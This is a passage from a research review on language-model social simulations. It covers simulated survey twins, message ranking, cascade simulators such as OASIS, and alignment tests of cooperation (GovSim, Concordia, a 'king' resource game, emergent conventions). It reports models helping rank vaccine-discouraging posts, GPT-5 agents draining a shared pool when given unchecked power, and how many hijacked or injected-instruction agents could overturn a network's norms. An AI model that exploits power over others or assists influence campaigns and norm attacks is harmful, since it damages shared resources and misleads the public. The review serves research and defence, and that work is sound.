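Part of the exaggeration arises because twins' answers vary too little within each condition, so the same difference between conditions gives a larger *d*. By the study's estimate, this accounts for 37% of the exaggeration for the best twins, and larger differences between conditions account for the rest. The 32.37 in the table is an extreme case. All 513 demographic agents in one condition chose the target answer and only one of 539 did in the other, so there was almost no spread to divide by. That one value cuts the demographic agents' correlation with people to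 0.05. Their correlation is 0.87 on another measure of effect size, which has an upper limit for yes-or-no outcomes.

Twins built from interviews exaggerated three of the four clear effects more with Opus 5.5, a newer model, than with GPT-4o, although Opus 5.5 was better at predicting individuals' survey answers. Anyone who used simulated effects to plan a real experiment would recruit too few people. Judging by the Opus twins' effects, 3 to 20 participants per condition would be enough for those four experiments, but the real effects call for 21 to 145.

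### Ranking similar messages

A simulator can rank experiments very well and still be useless for choosing between messages. Suppose researchers test three messages about each of three topics and measure how many points each message shifts opinion.

| Subject | True effects of messages A, B and C | Predicted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Vaccines | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Recycling | 9, 10, 11 | 11, 10, 9 |

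The correlation across all nine messages is 0.91, because the simulator correctly predicts that opinions on recycling move more easily than opinions on taxes. But it ranks the messages within each subject in reverse order, so a campaigner who relied on it would pick the weakest one each time. Real simulators are unlikely to be this wrong, but the example shows that a correlation like 0.85, calculated across many experiments, is little evidence that a simulator ranks the messages correctly within any of them.

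Megastudies more closely resemble what a campaigner does because they test many interventions side by side, usually on the same outcome. The final version of the 70-experiment study included 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. The correlations were lower than in the main set but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, so simulators seem to have some predictive ability even when the treatments are more alike.

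Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. The effects in that experiment could differ from each other much more than the effects of two drafts of the same advertisement do.

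The 70-experiment study also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a Covid-19 vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help somebody choose the most damaging ones from an existing set. The test is the most direct evidence that the ability to predict a message's effect extends to manipulation, though it concerns one much-discussed subject and what people say they intend to do.

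Small changes in wording are a particular problem for the models. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's ratings significantly less well, though the size of the drop differed between models. The experiment measured moral judgements, not persuasion, but a campaigner editing a slogan also needs to predict how people will react to a small change in wording. A model that has learned typical reactions to familiar texts may fail to predict how such a change affects those reactions.

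Developers could try to improve the ranking by training on experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies held out of the training, their best model's predictions were 36% better aligned with the distribution of human answers. They also tested models on new conditions of studies that were partly in the training data, which roughly matches the situation of a campaigner who has already tested a few messages on real people. A better match to the distribution of answers improves population fidelity, but it doesn't necessarily make the predicted difference between two conditions more accurate, and a campaigner needs that difference to choose which message to send.

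People already use simulators to rank messages. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a working paper about panics among bank customers, first compared simulated customers' responses with human benchmarks. It then used the model to estimate how many customers would withdraw their money after reading messages that varied in tone, strength and content. Personal messages with strong reassurance worked best in the simulation. A bank that acted on this result would be assuming that a simulator that passed a check on some messages is also reliable on new variants of them. That is plausible when the variants differ a lot, but much less so when they differ by a phrase.

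The evidence that simulators can rank similar messages is limited. It suggests that they do better than chance and perhaps about as well as experts, which could be enough to narrow 50 drafts to five, but it doesn't show that they can reliably pick the best of those five.

### What people do

Most of these tests measure survey answers. An influence campaign may need people to act, for example by voting, staying at home or refusing a vaccine, and a message can change someone's survey answers without changing their behaviour.

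In one large test on behaviour, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. Accuracy was lower for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects of political messages. Published experiments are also the most likely to appear in a model's training data, which may have raised the overall accuracy.

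Batistoni and colleagues ran a more demanding test on two trials that promoted Covid-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana, where official records showed who had been vaccinated. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, and the other four interventions had no clear effect. In Ghana, a small cash payment raised vaccination by 13.3 points. Vaccination fell by 3.2 points after a health message, but that drop could easily have been chance.

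The researchers gave each model a description of the trial, the participant and the intervention, and it returned a probability that the person would get vaccinated. They tested GPT-4o without further training and four open-weight models with and without it. Training on related trials and surveys was not enough to make the predictions accurate. The four models trained this way estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points. One model without further training came close to the Swedish results overall, but only because it predicted that about 2% of people would get vaccinated regardless of the intervention.

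The researchers also trained the models on a random fifth of the trial itself, as a pilot, and tested them on another three-fifths. The table shows the typical error in the predicted effects, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own results | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect from any intervention | 2.3 | 10.2 |

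In Sweden, the trained models did no better than a prediction that nothing would work. Some did better than that in Ghana, but sampling noise alone could produce an error of up to 14.3 points there, so the trial can't show whether a model has learned the effects. The Swedish models were noticeably better at predicting which individuals would get vaccinated, but still put the effect of the payment at only 1.6 to 2.8 points.

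Two models appeared to succeed. GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, and the open-weight model Qwen3 32B came close on all three Ghanaian interventions. Both models were trained after the trials were published. GPT-4o's estimate is also closer to the published figure than to the 4.7 points in the test portion of the data, which suggests memorization but doesn't prove it. However, OLMo 2's public training data includes the Swedish trial, and that model failed to reproduce the results.

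These trials tested payments and nudges more than persuasive writing, and used models well behind the best available in late 2026, so a stronger model might predict the effects of messages better. But any model would have trouble ranking interventions when most of them change behaviour by only a point or two. It would have to be accurate to within a fraction of a point, and researchers would need a huge trial to check whether it was.

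A simulator could still help alongside a small test on real people. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) recommend this over replacing participants. The method estimates the effect in a large simulated sample, measures the prediction error for a smaller group of real participants, and corrects the estimate by that error. It gives poor predictions little weight. Zhu and colleagues sometimes improved their estimates by adding simulated answers to human samples that overrepresented certain groups. In the Swedish vaccination trial, the best gain in precision was equivalent to adding about 250 people to a sample of 1,657. A simple regression on four survey questions about vaccines, without a language model, did nearly as well.

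## How well simulated networks match real ones

Most tests so far gave one simulated person one text to react to. Collective fidelity depends on how people react to each other, so it needs separate tests against records of what happened on real platforms.

### How OASIS works

Yang and colleagues designed OASIS to imitate X or Reddit with up to a million agents. As in other social media simulators, agents repeatedly see a feed and act on it. An environment server stores the platform's state in a database, with tables for users, posts, comments, follower links, past actions and recommended posts. The recommendation rule draws on these tables. Agents choose among up to 21 actions, including muting someone and searching for posts.

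A clock determines when agents take their turns, and each step represents three minutes. Each agent has a probability of being active for each of the 24 hours of the day. For agents based on real users, these probabilities come from the users' posting habits.

For the largest run, Yang and colleagues put 196 real accounts with many followers at the centre of the network and generated a million ordinary users around them. An ordinary agent had a 1% chance of acting at each of the 60 steps, so it acted 0.6 times on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, adds that some actions don't call the language model. These shortcuts let 24 graphics processors finish the run within a week, but the low chance of acting meant that about 55% of the million ordinary agents never acted.

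### Comparisons with real cascades

The main test of OASIS was much smaller. Yang and colleagues took 198 real cascades (records of how a post spread from user to user), each involving 100 to 700 people, from two collections of Twitter rumours. For each cascade, they gave the agents those people's profiles, follower links, earlier posts and active hours, released the original post, and compared the simulated cascade with the real one.

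Yang and colleagues measured how many users each post reached, the length of the longest chain of reposts (depth), and the largest number of users at any one level of the chain (breadth). The typical error was about 30%. On average, the simulated posts reached about the right number of users and had about the right breadth, but the chains were too short. Yang and colleagues attribute the short chains to a simplified recommendation rule and thin profiles of the users in the middle of a chain. They also caution that averages can hide errors, since too much spread for one rumour can offset too little for another.

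Short chains matter for studying influence campaigns. If a few large accounts broadcast a rumour, a platform can stop most of the spread by acting on those accounts, but that won't work if ordinary people keep passing the rumour on. OASIS seems to underestimate this person-to-person spread, and IO Factory, the influence-campaign simulator built on OASIS, may do so too.

In the million-agent run, Yang and colleagues released four true news stories and four false versions they had made up. The false versions prompted more posts on every topic. Nobody had posted these false stories on X, so there were no real cascades to compare with the simulated ones.

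OASIS agents also differed from people in a simulated version of a voting experiment. In the 2013 original, Muchnik and colleagues gave new comments on a real website a single upvote or downvote and watched how later readers voted. Agents behaved much like people after an upvote. After a downvote, people tended to push the score back up, while agents pushed it further down. A manipulator who trusted this simulation would overestimate how much early downvotes lower a comment's score.

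Other simulators have done better on particular measures. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026), which simulates cascades to detect fake news early, reports that they closely match real ones in depth and in the mix of supportive and critical comments. Building the personas from real comments improved the match. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) compares language-model agents with simpler alternatives, including classical models in which a post spreads much like an infection. With the same population of users, only the simulator with many language-model agents distinguished hateful posts from harmless ones. One would hope for this from agents that can read, but the comparison covers only three hateful cascades on Bluesky and one harmless one.

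### Why believable output is not validation

Many studies never compare their simulations with real data. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to imitate human social behaviour. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective checks, such as asking people whether the output looked plausible, and 15 of those used no other kind. Roughly half of the 35 included some objective comparison with outside evidence. Most reported a single run, although the same simulation can end differently each time. One person classified the studies. The search dates from March 2025, so the proportions may have changed since.

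A plausible transcript is weak evidence that a simulated network matches a real one, because language models are trained to write plausible text and untrained readers have trouble telling it from human writing. Some studies ask another language model to judge realism, which is worse because models tend to favour their own output. *PolicySim* (2026), a simulator for testing platform policies, still uses a language model to rate how convincingly its agents mimic human activity, alongside other measures.

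Even an objective check can test the wrong behavior. For example, showing that agents use realistic slang doesn't help much if researchers want to know whether a new feed makes a platform less hostile, because for that they need agents that share, reply and follow as people do.

Reproducing a known social pattern is also limited evidence that a simulation is realistic. One study in the review found the friendship paradox among its agents, meaning that most had fewer friends than their friends had on average, and others found echo chambers. Language models are trained on research about both patterns, so the agents may be repeating published findings, a problem that Larooij and Törnberg call data leakage.

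Cost makes thorough checking harder. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simulation of 100 agents, each interacting ten times per step for 100 steps, needs 100,000 calls to the model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 even with the cheapest model.

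Older agent-based models often lacked validation too, but one as simple as Schelling's can be useful without it because anyone can follow how its rule produces the result. Nobody can trace a language model's decisions this way, so trust in a generative simulator has to come from how well it matches data. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that most generative simulators are currently neither easy to understand nor well validated.

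### Simulated users and the accounts they copy

A more direct test is to have an agent reply to a post that a real person replied to and compare the two replies. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, did this on X with a small Llama model. They scored the replies partly with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the score for English replies from 0.019 to 0.239, but for German replies only from 0.005 to 0.021. They recommend that researchers validate a simulator in the setting where they will use it, since success in one language is weak evidence of success in another.

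Münker and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 98% of the time in English and 71% in German. But half of the test cases were posts that the user had replied to, whereas people on a real platform reply to few of the posts they see. High accuracy on this test therefore doesn't show that a simulator would produce a realistic number of replies.

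*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* calls a similar task "conditioned comment prediction". The model receives up to 29 of a real person's earlier exchanges and must write that person's next reply. The researchers tested three models with 8 billion parameters on 650 users in each of three languages. Without fine-tuning, a written biography of the user was a poor substitute for the user's comments. Llama's English replies were nearly five times as long as the real ones when it had only a biography, but 12% longer when it had the comments.

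After fine-tuning, giving Llama the user's comments made its replies only slightly closer to the real ones. The score for shared words was 0.229 with the comments and 0.207 with no information about the user. Most of the match apparently came from the subject of the post and the general style of replies on X, much as the average answer accounted for most of the digital twins' accuracy on surveys. In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning corrected the length of the replies but moved their meaning further from what people had written.

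The replies can also get the attitude wrong. One user replied to a complaint about a pointless meeting with "Story of my life", while the fine-tuned agent wrote "You should be grateful you have a job." A larger model might avoid that mistake, and both tests used models far smaller than today's best. Still, a hostile reply could send a conversation in a different direction from a sympathetic one.

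In political discussion, agents tend to exaggerate the traits they are given. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) modeled agents on 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 American presidential election on X. Six models replied to the same posts that these people had replied to. In one version, the model received only a score for the person's political leaning. In the other, it received the person's usernames, biography and 30 of their posts.

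Giving the agents the posts as well as the score made them more partisan. When DeepSeek's agents represented Republicans, the share of their replies that took the Republican side rose from about 45% to 95%. When they represented politically neutral people, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The agents also overused symbols of political identity. DeepSeek's used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and some of Donald Trump's campaign hashtags 10 to 15 times as often. An automatic classifier labeled about 5% of the real replies toxic, and Google's agents exceeded that rate when they had the posts.

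Nudo and colleagues call this generative exaggeration, and found that it affected right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. This seems to contradict the Stanford interview study, in which richer information made agents less stereotyped, but the kind of information may explain the difference. The two-hour interviews covered people's whole lives, while these posts came from a collection about the election, so someone who mostly writes about other subjects could look consistently partisan. Nudo and colleagues accept that a broader sample of posts might have given different results.

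### How small errors grow in a network

In these tests each agent wrote a single reply. In a simulated network, other agents read that reply and respond to it, so its errors can spread. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem the "micro-to-macro validity gap", in which flaws in the language model alter how agents behave, and interaction then turns the altered behaviour into group patterns that look realistic but lack valid causes.

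Suppose a town has two camps, with opinions of −5 and +5 on a scale from −10 to 10. The real camps argue for months and nobody changes their mind, so the gap stays at 10. In one simulation, the agents are slightly too agreeable, and each round of discussion narrows the gap by 5%. In another, they are slightly too extreme, and each round widens it by 5%.

| Rounds of discussion | Real gap | Agents slightly too agreeable | Agents slightly too extreme |
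|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.0 | 16.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.8 | 20 (the maximum) |

After one round, hardly anyone would notice an error, but each round starts from the errors of the last. After 50, the first simulation shows a consensus that doesn't exist, and the second shows a town divided between the two most extreme positions. Adding agents wouldn't help. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large population, but these agents all run on the same model and err in the same direction.

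Researchers have seen simulated networks drift towards both agreement and polarisation. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes simulated discussions in which models trained to be helpful and harmless drift towards agreement, while conflict persists on real platforms. In one OASIS experiment, 196 agents with cautious views discussed whether a writer should risk everything to write a great novel, and their advice became more cautious over time. The effect was stronger in a model without safety guardrails. Groups of people can also become more extreme through discussion, but the experiment had no human discussion to compare the size of the shift against. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) traces polarisation in simulated networks to how researchers construct the personas, so the same simulator might produce a calm network or a divided one depending on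 a few lines of description.

Taillandier and colleagues propose two checks, which they have not yet tried out. One tracks how much the spread of opinion has shrunk:

homogenisation = 1 − (current variance ÷ starting variance)

The result is 0 if the spread hasn't changed and 1 if everyone agrees. In the agreeable town it is about 0.64 after ten rounds. Since real groups sometimes come to agree, researchers would still need human data to tell whether the convergence is false. For the other check, they replace the agents with ones that make each choice as often as the originals did but never read each other's messages. If the network ends up in the same state, the simulated conversations probably didn't produce it.

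A correct result for the whole network doesn't show that the agents are realistic either. If a simulator combined overly agreeable agents with an overly divisive feed, the two errors could cancel out and keep the gap at 10. The simulator would then match the real town but wrongly predict the effects of a different feed.

### Exploration before forecasting

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, acknowledge many of these faults but think researchers can fix them. For example, training a model to be a polite assistant makes it too agreeable, so they suggest asking it to predict, as an expert, what people would do instead of role-playing them. They also expect more capable models to help.

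In the meantime, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding false alarms. If removing the repost button calms a simulated network, a researcher has an idea worth testing on people, and a wrong idea leads to one failed experiment. They expect complete studies to come later, including studies of policies too large to try on real people. Researchers could partly validate those by testing individual components on human participants.

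Testing components is sensible, but the example of the two camps shows that agents that are only 5% off can pass an individual test and still produce the wrong network. The main results that Anthis and colleagues cite are the 70 survey experiments, the Stanford twins, and Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments. These also come from people who answered alone, so they are better evidence for simulated surveys than for simulated networks.

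Critics mostly agree with them about present uses. Larooij and Törnberg see a role for generative simulators in the early stages of developing a theory. Taillandier and colleagues accept exploratory use if a pattern persists across new random seeds, reworded prompts and a change of model, and if evidence could in principle prove it wrong. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) makes a similar demand in its title. The two sides disagree mainly about forecasting. Taillandier and colleagues consider precise predictions currently unsupported, though they leave open whether better models could change that.

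### Campaigns that never ran

Even with better models, a campaigner who simulates ten versions of a rumour and releases only the most promising one cannot know whether another would have spread further. If the released version spreads about as far as predicted, that is still weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because luck affects how far a post spreads and the same rumour might have failed on another day.

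Münker and colleagues see getting evidence about how alternatives would work as the key challenge in studying how platforms affect public debate. Simulation is attractive because it can test a feed or message that no platform has used, but then there is no real record to compare the results with. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) notes that simulations of new phenomena often lack benchmark data or a human baseline. Larooij and Törnberg add that language models can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data, so a simulator may be least reliable in the new situations where its results are hardest to check.

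Randomised experiments on people offer a partial solution, because the control group shows what would have happened without the change. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the simulated effect of an intervention with the results of a field experiment on people. Its agents browse a feed of 40 posts at each of 20 steps, and the researchers vary the number, position or source of certain posts. Anthis and colleagues also encourage researchers to register their predictions publicly before anyone collects the human data, which would rule out data leakage and make failures harder to hide.

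Experiments on networks are difficult because people in the control group may see what their friends in the treatment group share. Assigning whole communities to one group or the other reduces this problem but requires many communities. Researchers also can't ethically spread disinformation through half of those communities to test a simulator, so evidence about harmful campaigns will have to come mostly from tests of harmless messages and from past campaigns.

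## Uses in alignment research: cooperation and the emergence of norms

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and most of its tests put one model in front of one user. But a model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group. Two shopping agents that each follow their instructions could still bid a price up far beyond what either owner wanted to pay. Researchers want to find such failures before companies deploy agents in large numbers. A simulator lets them run the same group many times with one thing changed, without risking anyone's money.

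### Concordia and its contest

Concordia is an open-source framework for building such simulations, with a design based on tabletop role-playing games. A program called the game master simulates the world. An agent states in ordinary language what it is trying to do, such as offering a merchant three coins for some apples. The game master determines whether the attempt succeeds, describes the resulting event and sends each agent what it can observe. In scored games, it also counts the points. Designers build agents from components, pieces of code that each add something to the model's prompt, such as relevant memories or the result of a calculation. Researchers can replace one component without changing the rest. Other developers have built simulators of manipulation on the same framework.

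*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference that tested whether agents could cooperate with strangers in unfamiliar situations. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around the model.

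The organisers wrote five families of scenarios in which cooperation is beneficial but selfishness is tempting. In one, workers can win higher wages if enough of them strike, but each earns more that day by going to work. In another, friends want to meet at the same pub but prefer different ones, and a pub may turn out to be closed. The others involve haggling over fruit, an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders, and a reality show made up of classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The teams practised on public versions, and the organisers then tested their agents on 14 new ones.

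Each agent played in two kinds of group. As a "resident", it and its copies formed the majority, alongside a few outsiders. This shows whether it keeps cooperating when it meets others who don't. As a "visitor", it joined a group that already had its own habits and had to work out what they were. An agent that always gives way might do well as a visitor but be exploited as a resident.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat a standard baseline. Average scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the top agents from the baseline. An agent that can persuade its colleagues to join a strike that benefits them all could use the same skill to persuade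 them to do something harmful.

The contest's method is more useful than its results. Several participants found that their agents did much better during practice than in the final test, which suggests the participants had tailored them to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text, and results from a small 2024 model are weak evidence about how well the models of late 2026 cooperate.

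### Sharing a lake

A simpler test is whether agents can share a resource without destroying it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulator called GovSim around this problem. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what the others caught, and talk. The fish left in the lake then double:

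next month's stock = 2 × (stock − total catch), up to a maximum of 100

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake is dead. A run lasts at most 12 months.

The five agents can keep catching 10 tons each indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If they keep catching even slightly more than that, the fish eventually run out.

| Monthly catch per agent (tons) | Stock at the start of each month (tons) | Outcome | Total catch per agent (tons) |
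|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100, 100, 100, 100, ... | Lasts all 12 months | 120 |
| 11 | 100, 90, 70, 30 | Empty in month 4 | 39 |
| 12 | 100, 80, 40 | Empty in month 3 | 32 |
| 20 | 100 | Empty in month 1 | 20 |

Overfishing is tempting because the whole group shares the resulting loss. Suppose one agent takes 11 tons while the others take 10 each. The lake grows back to only 98 tons, so the group must catch two tons less next month to restore it. If everyone shares that cut equally, the first agent gains one ton and loses 0.4.

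Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and two mathematically equivalent scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, running each model five times per scenario. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 6, the open-weight Qwen-110B in 3, and the original GPT-4 in 1. Smaller models typically destroyed the resource in the first month.

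When the researchers stopped the more successful models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. The models also had trouble thinking ahead. When asked to choose a catch on their own, outside the simulation, they picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Piatti and colleagues therefore tried "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But that amount was the sustainable limit, so part of the improvement may have come from giving the models a number they would otherwise have had to calculate.

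Cooperation was fragile even in the best model. After three months, the researchers added a newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer started with a huge catch and the others persuaded it to take smaller ones.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated some of the fishing experiments and again found that large models could sustain the lake's fish stock, while smaller ones failed without the added sentence. They also mixed models in one group and found that DeepSeek-V3 could lead the weaker GPT-4o-mini to fish with more restraint. This is encouraging because real networks of agents will contain many different models.

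The lake has since become a standard test. *Kant-Q* (2026), a learning algorithm with no language model, reaches the ideal catch of 10 tons a month for all 12 months. *Theory of Scene* (2026) shows a run in which five language-model agents each choose 10 tons at the outset, after a prompt that has them work out their roles and what they share. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) makes the problem harder by shrinking the lake. Each agent needs seven tons a month to survive, or 35 for all five, but in the worst case the lake can eventually supply only 28. Variations like this are useful because the original is now so well known that a model trained in 2026 may have read that the answer is 10 tons. A perfect score on the original lake would therefore be weak evidence that the model cooperates in general.

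### What happens when one agent has more power

Newer models look much better in a similar game, but the game is easier. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a shared pool of $120 that doubles each round, up to its original size, for 12 rounds. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 kept the pool alive in all five of their runs. So did GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o failed in nearly half its GovSim runs and GPT-4o-mini did poorly on the lake. The likely reason is the scoring:

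points per round = dollars taken ÷ 3 + dollars left in the pool ÷ 4

An agent that takes another $3 gains one point, but it immediately loses three quarters of a point from its share of what is left. In GovSim, agents earn nothing that month from fish they leave in the lake, so the temptation to take more is stronger. Borah's agents also can't talk to each other. The results therefore don't show how GPT-5 would do in GovSim.

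Borah's more important finding is that GPT-5's cooperation broke down under one form of unequal power. Three "peasants" chose first, then a "king" saw their choices and could take anything that remained. GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to 0%, and its pools lasted 3.8 rounds on average. GPT-4o still survived every run. When the last mover was a "boss", who could take no more than anyone else, GPT-5 survived every run too. The king's unlimited right to take seems to have caused the breakdown, since the boss also moved last.

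An inability to work out a sustainable amount doesn't explain the collapses. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, but as king it took 96% of what the peasants left and emptied the pool in the first round. A developer who had tested either model only among equals would have concluded that it could be trusted with a shared budget. That mistake could be costly if the developer then put one agent in charge of the others.

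### How a population settles on a convention

Groups also need conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Either side will do as long as everyone picks the same one. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language models can agree on a convention with nobody in charge.

Each population usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could see its last five games, but the prompt never mentioned a wider population. Even so, the whole population came to use a single letter. Populations using three of the four models reached agreement within about 15 rounds, and those using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer.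 Populations of 200 also agreed on a letter.

Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. In one test with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is no different from chance, but populations of these agents favoured M. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the agents handled mixed experiences. An agent that played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M in its next game 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents settled on M, others met it more often, and its lead grew.

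This is a strong argument for testing groups of agents. A developer who checked each agent before its first game would find no bias, but the population would still develop one. A bias toward one letter of the alphabet is harmless, but the same process might lead a network of hiring agents to favour one kind of applicant.

The researchers then tried to overturn the convention. They started with a population that agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always played another. With enough of these agents, everybody switched. The share needed ranged from 2% in the easiest case, with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48), to 67% in the hardest, with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker of two letters without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people found a tipping point of about 25%.

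Critics objected that the models might have learned about such games from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues pointed to the collective bias and the tipping points, which go beyond reaching agreement. The bias also appeared when they replaced the letters with random strings of characters. The objection would be more damaging if the agents stood for people than if the question is how AI agents behave, because deployed models will have been trained on the same texts. It still matters whether the models recognise the game, because they might act differently in a real negotiation that does not resemble it.

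### Agents that never change their minds

*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (October 2026) studies opinions with its simulator, EXAM, which connects 104 agents in a network where each has about six neighbours. A few agents are extremists, whose prompts fix their answers at one end of a seven-point scale and tell them never to change them. The ordinary agents read what reaches them, keep a diary and answer the same questions after each round.

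In a scenario based on the 2008 financial crisis, the ordinary agents' answers moved 2.79 points towards panic when there was one extremist among the 104, 2.80 points when there were five, and 2.76 when there were ten. The researchers compared the final answers with a survey taken before anyone interacted, and never let the same agents discuss the crisis without an extremist, so the experiment can't establish that one extremist can frighten a whole society. The discussion or the crisis itself may have caused most of the panic, which would explain why the number of extremists made little difference.

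The choice of model mattered more. In an election scenario with five extremists, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus moved 2.8 to 2.9 points towards the extremists' answers and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.5 points in the first round but then drifted back to 0.9 points from where it started, a difference that a one-round simulation would not have shown.

The prisoner's dilemma scenario is better evidence because here the researchers also ran the same population without extremists. In this game, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each does better individually by defecting. The extremists always defected, and the cooperation rate of GPT-5.5 populations fell from 95% to 83%. Five constant defectors among 104 agents would lower the rate to about 91% even if nobody reacted to them. The other eight points or so presumably came from ordinary agents becoming less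 trusting. This effect is much smaller than the opinion scenarios suggest.

### A number that defenders and attackers both want

Suppose a company runs 1,000 purchasing agents that have settled on a norm of refusing unverified sellers. If a simulation shows that 30 hijacked agents could overturn the norm, the company can set an alarm to go off when it detects ten. A fraudster who reads the same result learns how many agents to hijack. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could use injected instructions to steer a network's norms.

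As the defender, the company has some advantages. It knows which model its agents use, how much they remember and who can join, and it can change all of these. An outsider has to guess, and with tipping points that range from 2% to 67%, a wrong guess could waste most of the effort. The company also needs to know the tipping point more than an attacker does, because an attacker can keep adding agents until the norm changes, but the company must know in advance how many are dangerous to stop the attack in time.

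On the other hand, many businesses build agents on the same few models. Three of the four models in the convention study were open-weight, so an attacker could rehearse on a private copy for as long as necessary. Safety training may not stop an attacker. The extremist agents were prompted to spread stories of election fraud and urge people to empty their bank accounts, and none of the models refused.

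Publishing the general finding seems to help defenders more than attackers, because few companies would otherwise think to test for a tipping point. The balance is less favourable for details that save an attacker work, such as tested prompts or the best positions in a particular network. In the epidemic scenario of the extremist study, one way of spreading messages produced a shift of 3.7 points when the extremists were the best-connected agents and 3.2 when their positions were random. It is also unclear how far these numbers apply to norms with real stakes, since agents may abandon an arbitrary letter much more readily than a rule that protects their owner's money.

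The models' tipping points would do little to help someone change a norm among people. The human experiment found a tipping point of 25%, which falls in the middle of a huge range for the models. Observations outside the laboratory also vary widely, from 0.3% for some changes in language to 30–40% for gender norms in corporate leadership. The main danger here is attacks on networks of AI agents, which differ from influence campaigns aimed at the public.

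### Whether this research needs realistic people

Most of this work studies agents that represent AI systems, so the agents don't need to behave like people. If GPT-5 empties the pool as king, a company planning to put it in charge of a budget has a reason to worry, regardless of how a human king would behave. Ashery and colleagues state that their agents aren't proxies for human participants.

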